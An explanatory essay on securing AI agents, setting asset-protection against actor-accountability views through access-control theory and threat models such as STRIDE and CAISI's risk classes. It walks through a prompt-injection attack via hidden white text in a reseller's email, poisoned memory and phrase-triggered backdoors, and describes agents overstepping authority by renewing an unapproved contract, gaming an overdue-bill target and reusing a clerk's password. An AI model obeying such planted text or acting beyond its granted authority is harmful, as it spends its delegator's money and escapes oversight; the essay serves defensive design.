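# AI agents as assets to protect and as actors to hold accountable

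## The two models of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model plus software that gives it tools, memory and credentials, so that it can act on outside systems. Companies use agents to process invoices, answer customers, write code and book travel. A company can think of an agent as an asset that outsiders may attack, steal or corrupt, like a database or a payment server. It can also think of the agent as an actor whose actions, like those of its staff, should be authorized beforehand and leave a record afterwards. Both models fit the same software, but the one engineers start from affects which dangers they list, what they let the agent do, what they record and who pays when something goes wrong.

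### What an agent consists of

The language model at the centre takes in text and produces text. It cannot pay a bill or open a file by itself. For that it depends on the harness, the software around the model that feeds it context, carries out its tool calls and may restrict them. (Some writers call this scaffolding.)

An agent works through a task in a loop. The harness puts together a block of text containing standing instructions, the request from the delegator (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) and any documents that seem relevant. The model responds with an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to look up a purchase order. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness ends the loop.

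Tools are functions the harness makes available to the model, such as searching a mailbox or calling a bank's payment interface. Credentials are the keys and tokens that outside systems use to identify the caller. Memory is text that the harness saves from one task and supplies in a later one.

The delegator's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that retrieved documents may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions do. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they place text in material the agent reads so that it follows their instructions instead of the delegator's. If the harness saves that text to memory, it can also affect other tasks and other users.

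An agent is also usually able to do more than it has the authority to do. For example, a payment credential gives it access to the payment system but does not specify which payments the company wants. A harness does not confine an agent by itself either. OpenAI points out that isolation depends on the environment where the agent runs and the controls around it.

### The asset view and the actor view

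The asset model treats the agent as something valuable that others may attack, steal or corrupt. A security team using this model looks for an adversary and a way in, such as a poisoned document, a leaked token or a tampered software component.

The actor view models the agent as the source of actions that need authorization and must be attributable. The team starts from an action and asks whether anyone permitted it and for whom the agent was working. These questions apply even when there is no adversary, because an agent can take a misaligned action, one that goes against the delegator's intent although no attacker caused it.

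Industry guidance now draws on both views. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, includes both attacks on agents and accidental harm from misaligned actions among the risks in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It adds that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats, a category that security teams otherwise apply mostly to employees. OpenAI advises teams to consider the agent as an actor within the enterprise when threat modelling, and not only as a service connected to a model provider.

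The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on the two subjects separately. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for advice on securing agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre asked how to identify and authorize them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the centre's questions as complementary to CAISI's request but distinct from it.

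### One payment with two possible causes

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a company's invoice processing. An employee doing this job compares each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor record, and refers anything unusual to someone else. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent can interpret the correspondence, choose among tools and continue when information is incomplete. This flexibility makes the agent useful, but it also leads to the problem in the example.

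The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, every component lets the payment through, even though nobody authorized a new contract. An employee would have recognised the renewal as a new commitment and asked. OpenAI places the renewal outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences, whatever the amount.

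This version has no attacker. The agent reads a routine expiry notice, the model infers that renewal helps with the job of paying invoices, and the harness sends the payment. The action is misaligned, though it looks fairly sensible.

Prompt injection could cause the same payment. A reseller who earns commission on renewals might email the accounts department about an unrelated bill. The email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any software reading it to renew the signing subscription at once. The agent opens the email to match the bill, the model treats the hidden text as an instruction to follow, and the harness sends the payment.

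The payment record can be identical in both cases, with the same vendor, amount and credential, and a properly formed request within the limit. An auditor with only that record could not tell whether anyone had attacked the company. A list of the documents the agent opened might not be enough either, since the agent could have had both the genuine notice and the reseller's email in its context. Someone would have to read the text, and even then some cases would stay unclear. Many honest renewal notices urge the reader to renew now, and if an agent obeys one, it is hard to say whether the vendor manipulated the agent or the agent misjudged its job.

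Agents have already made purchases that their users did not want. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) raise the issue of how to handle erroneous purchases and cite a February 2025 Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, in which ChatGPT's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

### What the choice of model changes

A threat list drawn up under the asset view will include the reseller's email, stolen payment tokens and poisoned memory. It will probably miss the agent's own inference, because no attacker is involved. A team using the actor view asks what the agent could do with its permissions, so it finds the unauthorized renewal whatever the cause. But that team may neglect the route of attack. If it only blocks the renewal, the hidden sentence stays in the mailbox for the next agent to read. Deleting the email and blocking the sender, on the other hand, would not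 stop an agent from drawing the same inference next month about another lapsing service.

The two models also call for different permissions. Engineers protect an asset by restricting who may instruct the agent, change its configuration or read its keys, whereas they govern an actor by restricting what the agent may bring about. OpenAI's remedy for the invoice agent takes the second approach. The agent gets authority only for its task, so it can process routine invoices but needs independent approval for a new commitment. The approval has to happen at an enforcement point outside the model, where software or a person allows or blocks a proposed action. Written instructions to the model are a weak substitute, since a malicious email can override them and the model can wrongly infer that they permit more than they do.

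Such a check would stop both versions of the payment without anyone first having to work out which version it was. This is a good argument for the actor view, but it has limits. Somebody must have classed renewals as new commitments in advance, because a cap on the amount would not have caught this one. Requiring approval for outgoing actions also does not undo what the agent has already read. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarizes customer files and drafts replies. A person can hold back a reply, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route.

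Under the asset view, the most relevant logs record what came in (messages, logins, changes to the harness). Under the actor view, they record what went out and on whose behalf. OpenAI's minimum list covers both, with entries for the person or system that started the work, the agent's identity and task, the relevant context, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. In the invoice example, investigators would need the context to tell the injected instruction from the agent's own inference. But OpenAI also tells companies to minimize or redact context where the content is sensitive, so a company that removes too much may lose that evidence.

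The cause also affects liability, a legal duty to compensate or be sanctioned for harm. If the reseller's email caused the payment, the company can pursue a wrongdoer, though others may ask whether the company protected the agent properly. If the agent's inference caused it, the dispute is among the company, the firms that supplied the model and the harness, and a vendor who took the money in good faith. OpenAI says that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. As a supplier, OpenAI has a stake in this question, and courts need not follow its guidance.

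### Three meanings of "principal"

Writers on agents use the word "principal" in three fields, and it picks out different parties in each.

The access-control sense goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". The invoice agent can be a principal in this sense. OpenAI recommends treating agents as non-human principals, with identities separate from the workforce's. If the agent uses an accounts clerk's login instead, the clerk's account is the principal, and the payment will be recorded under the clerk's name.

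The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which carries duties such as loyalty. The relationship arises when one person (the principal) assents to another (the agent) acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants it done.

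Desai and Riedl illustrate the test with an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. They conclude that the assistant probably had authority, given the hurry and the lack of further instructions. The lapsing subscription is a harder case, because a human clerk could reasonably believe that the company wants its signing service to keep working, but would have much less reason to believe that it wants the clerk to sign a new contract.

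That comparison is limited because Desai and Riedl regard AI agents as tools, which cannot consent to a relationship. They use agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do both.

AI developers use the word "principal" in a third sense. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, "principals" are the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its platform, and the users of those products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes a "chain of command" that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

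If the invoice agent ran on Claude, its principals in this sense would include the company that set it up and the clerk who gave it the task. The reseller would not be one, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared email as information, not commands. Claude is trained to do this, but the training can fail. The hidden sentence works exactly when the model gives weight to someone who is not a principal. Being a principal also doesn't give anyone access to accounts, because the payment system checks credentials and has no information about whose wishes the model was weighing.

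Here, "principal" has its access-control sense unless the context is agency law or a model's training. "Delegator" means the person or organisation the agent acts for.

### What it means to hold an agent accountable

The NIST glossary defines accountability in more than one way. Under one definition, an individual is entrusted with equipment or information and must answer for its loss or misuse. Under another, accountability is a property of systems that ensures an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity. An AI agent can be accountable only in a sense close to the second.

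"Accountable" here therefore means attributable and correctable. An action is attributable if people can establish which agent took it, for whom and under what authority. An agent is correctable if people can stop it, revoke its credentials, narrow its authority or change its harness. Calling an agent accountable in this sense does not imply that it is conscious or that it is a legal person, although Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* argues that the law should extend personhood to autonomous systems. Nor does it imply that punishing the agent would be useful. Agency law disciplines human agents partly through the threat of lost pay and lawsuits, but Desai and Riedl observe that software does not respond to penalties as a person does.

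People and organisations remain answerable for harm, and attributing an action does not settle which of them must pay. Even if a complete log showed that the invoice agent renewed the subscription during a clerk's task, with the company's credential and after reading the reseller's email, the parties could still disagree about who should bear the cost.

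## Subjects, objects and principals in access-control theory

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which users and programs may do what to which resources. Much of its vocabulary dates from around 1970, when many people shared one large computer and a faulty program could destroy a stranger's files. A subject is the active party that makes a request, and an object is what the request acts on. An AI agent is a subject when viewed as an actor and an object when viewed as an asset, and the theory has allowed one program to be both since its earliest papers.

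### The access matrix

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) starts from the need to protect users from one another's malice or error, and notes that the reasons are just as strong for protecting programs from one another. Its first model is a computer whose running programs share nothing and communicate only by messages. The system adds the sender's identity to each message, so no program can impersonate another, and the receiving program decides whether to comply. Under this model, sharing data took a lot of private arrangement between the programs' owners, and nobody could regain control of a runaway program, because no program could stop or destroy another.

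Lampson closed both gaps with a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, a context in which a program runs with certain powers. Each column stands for an object, such as a file or a terminal. The cell A[i, j] lists what domain i may do to object j. If domain 2 tries to read file 1, the program that handles files checks A[2, file 1] and refuses unless the cell contains "read".

Lampson lists domains among the typical objects, so a domain has a column as well as a row, and other domains can hold rights over it. A domain with "control" over another can delete entries from the other's row. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add entries to that object's column. Lampson also gave each right a flag that determines whether its holder may pass the right on. If there were no such flag, an "undebugged subordinate domain" could give away access to whatever it could reach.

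In *Protection: Principles and Practice* (1972), Graham and Denning developed a version of the matrix whose rows belong to subjects. Subjects also have columns, which record the rights other subjects hold over them. One such right is "indirect". As Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman explain in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), a subject with this right to a second subject can use the second subject's access to a file without any access of its own. Debugging needs something like this because, as Lampson observed, a debugger must be able to do everything the program under test can do, while protecting its own data from that program's faults. Graham and Denning gave debugging as an example of cooperation between "mutually suspicious subsystems".

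Harrison and colleagues define the state of a system as a triple (S, O, P), where S is the set of subjects, O is the set of objects and P is the access matrix. S is a subset of O, so every subject is also an object. An ordinary file never makes a request, so it is an object without a row in the matrix.

Almost two decades later, Sandhu and Samarati's tutorial *Access Control* (1994) still called this a "subtle point that is often overlooked". It gives the example of a program that starts several others to help with its task. The parent can usually suspend or terminate these helpers, which also make requests of their own.

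### A matrix for the invoice agent

The agent that renewed a signing subscription fits easily into such a matrix. Suppose the company lets it read the accounts mailbox and the vendor records, and pay bills from the company's account.

| Subject | Invoice agent | Accounts mailbox | Vendor records | Company account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | configure, stop | – | – | – |
| Accounts clerk | instruct, stop | read | read, write | pay |
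| Invoice agent | – | read | read | pay |
| Outside mail sender | – | send | – | – |

The actor view concerns the agent's row, which lists what it may do, and the asset view concerns its column, which lists who may instruct, reconfigure or stop it. Protecting the company's money requires both. The administrator has no right to make payments but can rewrite the agent's standing instructions so that it pays a friend's invoices, a risk that the account's column doesn't show.

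Few systems store a full matrix, because most of its cells are empty. Sandhu and Samarati describe the two usual ways of dividing it. An access control list stores a column with its object, so a mail server has a list of who may read each mailbox. A capability list stores a row with its subject. Access control lists make it easy to find out who can reach a given object, but finding everything one subject can reach means checking the list of every object in the system. With capability lists, the second search is easy and the first is hard. By 1994, most operating systems used access control lists. A company that uses them can quickly look up who may stop its invoice agent, but to learn what the agent may do, it has to check the lists at the mail server, the vendor database and the bank, and it may well miss a system.

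### How a mail sender gets the use of the agent's row

The outside sender in the matrix has no right to pay and no rights over the agent, but can still cause a payment through a series of accesses that the matrix permits. The "send" right lets the sender put an email in the accounts mailbox, which the agent is allowed to read. If the model follows the hidden sentence in that email, the payment system finds "pay" in the agent's row and transfers the money.

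The general rule takes one line. If a subject s can write to an object x, and an agent a reads x into its context, then s may be able to bring about anything in a's row:

write ∈ A[s, x] and read ∈ A[a, x] ⟹ s may cause any action r ∈ A[a, o], for any object o.

("Send" counts as writing here.) The rule also applies across a chain of agents. If the invoice agent saves notes that a second agent reads, the mail sender may also be able to use the rights in the second agent's row.

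The agent's column therefore omits some of the people who can influence it. It lists the clerk and the administrator but not the mail sender. To find the mail sender, a security team has to check the column of every object the agent may read. The team therefore needs the agent's row, which comes from the actor view, to draw up the asset view's list of attackers. Each read permission adds people who might steer the agent, and they could achieve more by steering it as it gains permissions to act.

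The best-known formal analysis of the matrix would not have revealed this. Harrison and colleagues asked whether a system is "safe", meaning that no sequence of commands can add a given right to the row of an unreliable subject that should not have it. They proved that no algorithm can decide this for every protection system. The question may still be answerable for a particular system, and they found an algorithm for one restricted class, which they admitted was "not terribly realistic". In the invoice example, nothing ever adds "pay" to the mail sender's row, so the system can be safe in their sense even though the reseller collects the commission.

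Their treatment of the "indirect" right suggests a way to fix this. They model an indirect read as a command that checks two conditions, enters "read" into the first subject's row and immediately deletes it. The matrix ends up unchanged, but the analysis records that the subject briefly had access. An analyst could add a similar command for the agent, which briefly enters "pay" into the row of anyone who can write to material the agent reads. The safety analysis would then correctly show that the right to pay can leak to those people.

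This answer is pessimistic because the rule gives only what the sender *may* cause. A conventional program with the same row as the agent might just pick the invoice number out of each email and look it up, and the hidden sentence would not affect it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, object to analyses that consider only how a system arranges its access rights, and blame this habit for supposed proofs that capability systems cannot enforce some basic policies. Their objection applies here because two programs with identical entries in the matrix can expose a company to very different risks if one of them might follow instructions in anything it reads. How often agents do so has to be determined empirically, not from the matrix.

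### Who answers for a row

Saltzer and Schroeder used the principal, their "unit of accountability", to connect a running program with someone who can answer for it, which an access matrix does not do by itself. The opening part of their paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, explains that when a person logs in, the system attaches an unforgeable label to the programs that then run. The system treats the principal named on the label as accountable for everything those programs do.

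Principals need not match people one to one. Someone with access to very valuable data might use a second principal, without that access, for everyday work, so that a slip cannot damage the data. A committee might share a principal that no member can use alone. An organisation does something similar when it gives its invoice agent an identity separate from the clerk's.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, which security engineers still cite. Designers should keep protection mechanisms small and simple (economy of mechanism), refuse access unless something permits it (fail-safe defaults) and check every access to every object (complete mediation). They should rely on keys and passwords instead of a secret design (open design) and, where feasible, require two separate keys (separation of privilege). Every program and user should have only the privileges needed to complete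 the job (least privilege). Designers should minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on (least common mechanism) and make protection easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly (psychological acceptability). Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a violation as a reason to review the design more closely.

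### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its access rights even if its code has no faults and no attacker has taken it over. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates users' programs into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The company's engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing file.

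Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler requested that the operating system open that file for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code for the debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone later granted the licence. The compiler could have checked for the name of the billing file, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the list of forbidden names with each new one. Refusing to write anywhere in SYSX would have stopped people who had good reason to put output there.

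The compiler had the authority of the user who ran it, plus additional authority from its licence. When it opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. The user did not have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. This is why Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. Some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. Under this scheme, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user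 with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

The same remedy works for the invoice agent, up to a point. Suppose the clerk gives the agent a capability with each invoice, good for paying that vendor that amount. The reseller's email can request a renewal, but it doesn't give the agent a capability for the signing service, and the agent has no other. The attack therefore fails even if the model tries to comply. For the same reason, the agent can't sign a renewal based on its own mistaken inference about the lapsing subscription.

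This arrangement leaves the clerk with most of the work. Companies want an agent that can find out which bills are due, and such an agent needs capabilities for many vendors before anyone knows which it will use. If the signing service is among them, the hidden sentence only has to influence the agent's choice. Hardy's compiler had two writing tasks, and a programmer could tell in advance which authority each needed and bind it to that task. A language model decides which tool to use, and for what purpose, as it works, after reading the clerk's request and the reseller's email in the same stretch of text. Capabilities therefore limit what a confused agent can do without preventing the confusion.

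Capabilities also make attribution harder. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a system that checks a program's capabilities does not check how the program got them, so the connection to an accountable user is "more diffuse" than with a list of authorized users. A company that gives its agent capabilities would need a separate record of who gave it each one.

### Acting as itself and acting for someone else

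When requests travel between computers, a server has to work out whose request it has received. For example, a payment system may get a message over an encrypted connection with a harness, an agent and perhaps a clerk behind it. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) bases its theory of such cases on a single relation between principals. A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if others may treat anything A says as though B had said it. In symbols, A ⇒ B and "A says s" together imply "B says s".

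In this theory, anything with a name can be a principal, and so can a communication channel. A server can therefore work backwards from a message. If the connection speaks for the agent and the agent speaks for the clerk, then a request that arrives over the connection counts as the clerk's. Only the clerk, or someone who already speaks for the clerk, can authorize the agent to speak for the clerk, so the reseller cannot gain that authority by claiming it in an email.

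But an agent that speaks for the clerk without qualification has all of the clerk's authority, and the payment system cannot tell the two apart. Lampson and colleagues therefore added compound principals, which can express an adopted role or delegated authority. "The agent for the clerk" is a separate principal, which the payment system can list with fewer rights than the clerk has in person. The system can also record both names.

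The theory also distinguishes delegation from quotation. When the agent reports that the clerk wants a bill paid, it is quoting the clerk, and the payment system has no evidence beyond the agent's report. To act *for* the clerk, the agent also needs the clerk's delegation, which is usually a signed token in today's systems.

Suppose the company also lets warehouse staff, who have no right to make payments, ask the invoice agent whether a supplier has been paid. If a warehouse worker tells the agent to pay a bill and the agent sends the request as itself, the payment system finds "pay" in the agent's row and pays, much as Tymshare's operating system opened the billing file. If the agent sends the request as "the agent for the warehouse worker", the payment system can refuse it. When the agent runs overnight to pay bills that are due, it acts as itself, and the company can give that principal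 whatever rights the night run needs. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes a working system with roles and delegations of this kind.

An AI agent's harness has to attach the label showing whether the agent is acting as itself or for the worker. If the model could choose between the two, as Tymshare's programs chose which authority to use, a well-written email might lead it to choose the wrong one.

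Even a correct label does not protect against the reseller. The clerk did start the task, so the renewal request arrives from "the agent for the clerk" with a valid chain of authority behind it. The payment system can establish who delegated to whom, but it cannot determine whose words led the model to make the request.

### When the program writes its own requests

All of this theory predates language models, and Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that agents break an assumption running through it. They divide the history of access control into generations and identify a core assumption for each. For the matrix and for capabilities, the assumption is that trusted code fixes the set of requests in advance. An agent, by contrast, is "a subject that writes its own program". It chooses the tool calls, their order and their arguments, and revises these choices as it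 reads new material.

An agent can have more permissions than its task requires even if its plan needs all of them. For example, an agent that has to draft a report from approved records could work locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. If an administrator assumes the second plan and removes every permission it doesn't need, the agent will still have permission to disclose the records, which the task doesn't require because the agent could do the work locally.

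The diagnosis seems too strong for the earliest papers. Lampson was designing for programs that needed protection from each other and for subordinate programs with bugs. Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release them. Harrison and colleagues deliberately left the order of commands open because in real systems accesses and changes in privileges "occur in an unpredictable order". These writers trusted the code that checks requests, but did not have to trust the programs that made them.

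The diagnosis fits later practice much better. Sandhu and Samarati describe bank accounts on which users can perform operations such as credit and debit but whose data they cannot access directly. The programs that carry out these operations need full permission to read and write the data, and their code keeps users to proper credits and debits. Much business software works this way, holding broad permissions but offering users only a few operations. If a company replaces such a program with an agent that inherits its permissions, the restrictions in the code are lost, although the matrix looks the same. Wei and Xiong make a similar point about role-based access control, which ties permissions to job functions and assumes that code running under a role behaves as the role requires.

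They want to keep the older principles, writing that "the classical canon survives", but they think it needs restating. Their own model states permissions as effects, such as money spent or data disclosed. When a plan has one step and the operations are fixed, the model reduces to the ordinary check of subject, object and right.

Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults carry over best to AI agents, because a guard can check a request against a list no matter who wrote the request. Wei and Xiong formalize this as a theorem that data cannot widen authority. The guard permits a request only if all of its effects lie within what the delegator granted, and the grant reaches the guard over a signed channel that emails and documents cannot write to. Text that the agent reads can therefore change what the agent requests, but not what the guard allows. The theorem requires every effect to pass through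 a guard and every tool to have an accurate description of its effects. Wei and Xiong concede that nobody can currently prove such descriptions correct for outside services.

Under the theorem, the reseller can also still influence choices that the grant leaves open. In Wei and Xiong's example, an agent has permission to send a summary to Alice, and a document it reads contains the words "also copy finance-bob". The guard refuses to send the copy. If the delegator had approved both Alice and Bob, though, the document could get the summary sent to Bob. In the same way, a company whose grant covers any approved vendor below a certain amount has already permitted the renewal.

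The results of Harrison and colleagues also hold for AI agents as stated. Their safety question covers every possible order of commands, so it already includes a subject that makes up its requests as it goes. An analyst who assumes that an agent might do anything its row of the access matrix permits does not need to predict the model's behavior, but the agent will then look dangerous in almost any useful configuration.

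The principle of economy of mechanism is a reason not to use the language model as the guard. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small because ordinary use does not reveal their errors, so people have to find them by inspecting the software line by line. Nobody can inspect a large language model in that way. Wei and Xiong also complain that an agent decides what is allowed on the basis of text that strangers online may have written. This is true when the model itself judges whether an action is permissible, but when a separate guard does, the context affects only the request.

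Separation of privilege needs more care than it used to. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, requiring two keys helps because no single accident or deception is then enough to compromise the system. But if a company has a second agent approve the first one's payments, and both agents read the reseller's email, one deception could be enough to fool both. A clerk who sees only the vendor, the amount and the words "new contract" is a better second approver, as long as the requests are few enough for the clerk to read them.

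Least privilege is the access-control principle that is hardest to apply to agents. It means granting only the smallest set of privileges needed to complete a job. An engineer could find that set for a compiler by studying its code. For an agent, the set depends on a plan that does not exist when the administrator sets the permissions, and different plans for the same job need different privileges. Wei and Xiong propose comparing the plans before trimming permissions. If a plan needs more than was granted, it goes back to the delegator as an explicit request for more. They have specified this arrangement but not yet measured how it performs in use.

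## Threat models: attacks on the agent and harm by the agent

An administrator can work out what might go wrong with an agent even without knowing which plan it will choose. Security engineers record this in a threat model, which lists who or what could cause harm, where the threat would enter, what the company is relying on and which controls would limit the damage. A company with an invoice agent needs two threat models, because attacks on the agent and harm by the agent start in different places.

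### STRIDE applied from both sides

STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat. Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. Tampering is changing data or software without permission. Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. Information disclosure is exposing data to people who should not have it. Denial of service is making a system unavailable to those who need it. Elevation of privilege is gaining the ability to do something one is not authorized to do.

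Engineers usually begin with a diagram of the programs, data stores and outside parties in a system. They draw a trust boundary wherever data pass from a part they trust less to one they trust more, and then go through the six categories for each part. An engineer who views the agent as an asset draws it inside the boundary, beside the payment system, and asks what outsiders could do to it, while one who views it as an actor draws it outside and asks what it could do to the mailbox, the vendor records and the company's account.

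| Category | Threat to the agent (asset view) | Threat from the agent (actor view) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A thief uses the agent's payment token and appears to be the agent | The agent finds the clerk's password in an old email and uses it |
| Tampering | An outsider plants a false note in the agent's memory | The agent saves its own mistaken note, and later tasks rely on it |
| Repudiation | The reseller denies sending the hidden instruction, and nobody kept the full email | The agent's report omits the renewal, and nobody can show who approved it |
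| Information disclosure | Hidden text leads the agent to put bank details in a payment reference | The agent mentions one vendor's discount in a payment reference to another |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the mailbox with fake invoices | The agent retries a failing payment until the bank locks the account |
| Elevation of privilege | A mail sender gets the use of the agent's right to pay | The agent uses its right to pay bills to take on a new contract |

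Elevation of privilege fits the actor view worst. The agent already had the right to pay through the payment system, so the renewal involves no new technical privilege. It counts as elevation only if the team judges the agent's conduct by what the company wanted rather than by what the payment system permits. A team that applies STRIDE mechanically could go through all six categories without recording the renewal.

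### The invoice agent's threats in detail

STRIDE sorts threats by their effect. To choose controls, the company also needs to know each threat's cause and entry point, and what the company was trusting when the harm occurred.

| Threat | Adversary | Entry point | What the company trusts | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Outside mail sender | Email or attached document | The agent's ability to tell data from instructions | Unwanted payment or disclosure | Approval outside the model |
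| Poisoned memory | Anyone whose text the harness has saved | Saved notes | Notes from earlier tasks | Unwanted payments in later tasks | Review and separation of saved notes |
| Stolen credentials | Thief | Log file, laptop or agent's context | Whoever presents the token | Payments the agent never requested | Short-lived tokens for one task |
| Tampered tool | Supplier, or an intruder at the supplier | Software update | The tool's description | Effects the agent did not request | Review of each change before use |
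| Error | None | Ambiguous or faulty invoice | The agent's reading of the invoice | Wrong or duplicate payment | Match with the purchase order |
| Overreach | None | Gap in the task description | The agent's view of what the job includes | Commitment nobody approved | Approval for new commitments |
| Gaming the task | None | Target that differs from the real aim | The measure of success | Payment of disputed bills to shorten the overdue list | Outcome checks the agent cannot influence |

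Prompt injection, poisoned memory, stolen credentials and tampered tools are attacks on the agent as an asset. The agent can also cause harm as an actor through error, overreach and gaming, which are misaligned actions it can take with valid access.

Poisoned memory is harder to investigate than ordinary prompt injection because the agent may act on it long after the attack. Suppose the reseller's email states that the company has approved all renewals of the signing service, and the harness saves this as a note. The clerk deletes the email. Months later, when the subscription is about to lapse, the harness supplies the note as part of the company's records, and the agent renews the subscription. Someone who examines only that task will find no outside text in it.

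A thief with the payment token can send payments from another computer while the agent is switched off, and the bank's records will still name the agent. These payments would bypass any check inside the harness. OpenAI therefore advises companies to also enforce authorization at the affected resource, which here is the payment system.

Tools can also become dangerous after the company has approved them. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write data after an update. The agent can then use this new ability, even though nobody at the company has decided whether it should.

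To compare threats with such different causes, OpenAI suggests estimating the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the invoice agent has a limit of $5,000 per payment but no daily limit, its maximum completed effect is emptying the account, not making a single $5,000 payment. It could make one payment after another because of a hidden instruction, or because it misread a failed payment and kept trying.

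### CAISI's three risk classes

In its request for information, CAISI set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and divided the risks that come from machine learning into three classes. The first covers adversarial attacks, either during training, through data poisoning, or during use, as in prompt injection. The second covers models with deliberately placed backdoors. The third covers "uncompromised models" whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity. CAISI's examples are specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal but not its purpose, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives.

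Attacks and backdoors are threats to the agent as an asset. A backdoored invoice agent might process thousands of bills correctly but pay any amount requested in a bill that contains a particular phrase. The company's tests would not reveal this unless they happened to include the phrase.

Uncompromised models belong to the actor view, and their inclusion matters because it means a security agency recognizes harm that involves no attacker. But CAISI still defines the harm in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which fit some misaligned actions better than others. An agent that reveals a vendor's discount breaches confidentiality, but the unauthorized renewal reveals nothing, corrupts no record and takes no system offline. Under a strict reading, the renewal might not count as a security risk unless "integrity" covers the company's commitments.

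The responses show a similar difficulty in defining "incident". *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a think-tank round-up of more than 80 filings, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both found existing federal definitions a poor fit for cases where an authorized agent causes harm. OpenAI's guide defines an incident more broadly, as any malfunction or abuse of an agent that had, or might realistically have had, an unauthorized effect. The renewal meets this definition regardless of its cause.

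NIST published its own analysis of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), as NIST AI 800-5. It found wide agreement that agents present novel security threats, that concerns about these threats discourage adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

Wallsten and Oh Lam, who give more detail on individual filings, describe indirect prompt injection, which arrives through material the agent reads, as the consensus top threat. Some respondents also discussed harm by agents. The telecoms company Ericsson described agents as "new insiders", and Docusign, which sells a document-signing service, warned of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. Agreement among respondents is a weak guide to how often each threat causes harm, because many of them sell security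 products. Wallsten and Oh Lam also observe that several are promoting their own designs for agent identity as the basis for a standard.

### OWASP's list and OpenAI's advice

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, covers agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Most of these are things an attacker might do or exploit, though tool misuse and cascading failures can also occur without one. "Rogue agents" is the entry closest to the actor view, but the name is misleading for everyday cases. Most people wouldn't call an agent rogue for renewing a useful subscription a little too readily, so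 a team that keeps a separate heading for rogue agents might leave such a case out.

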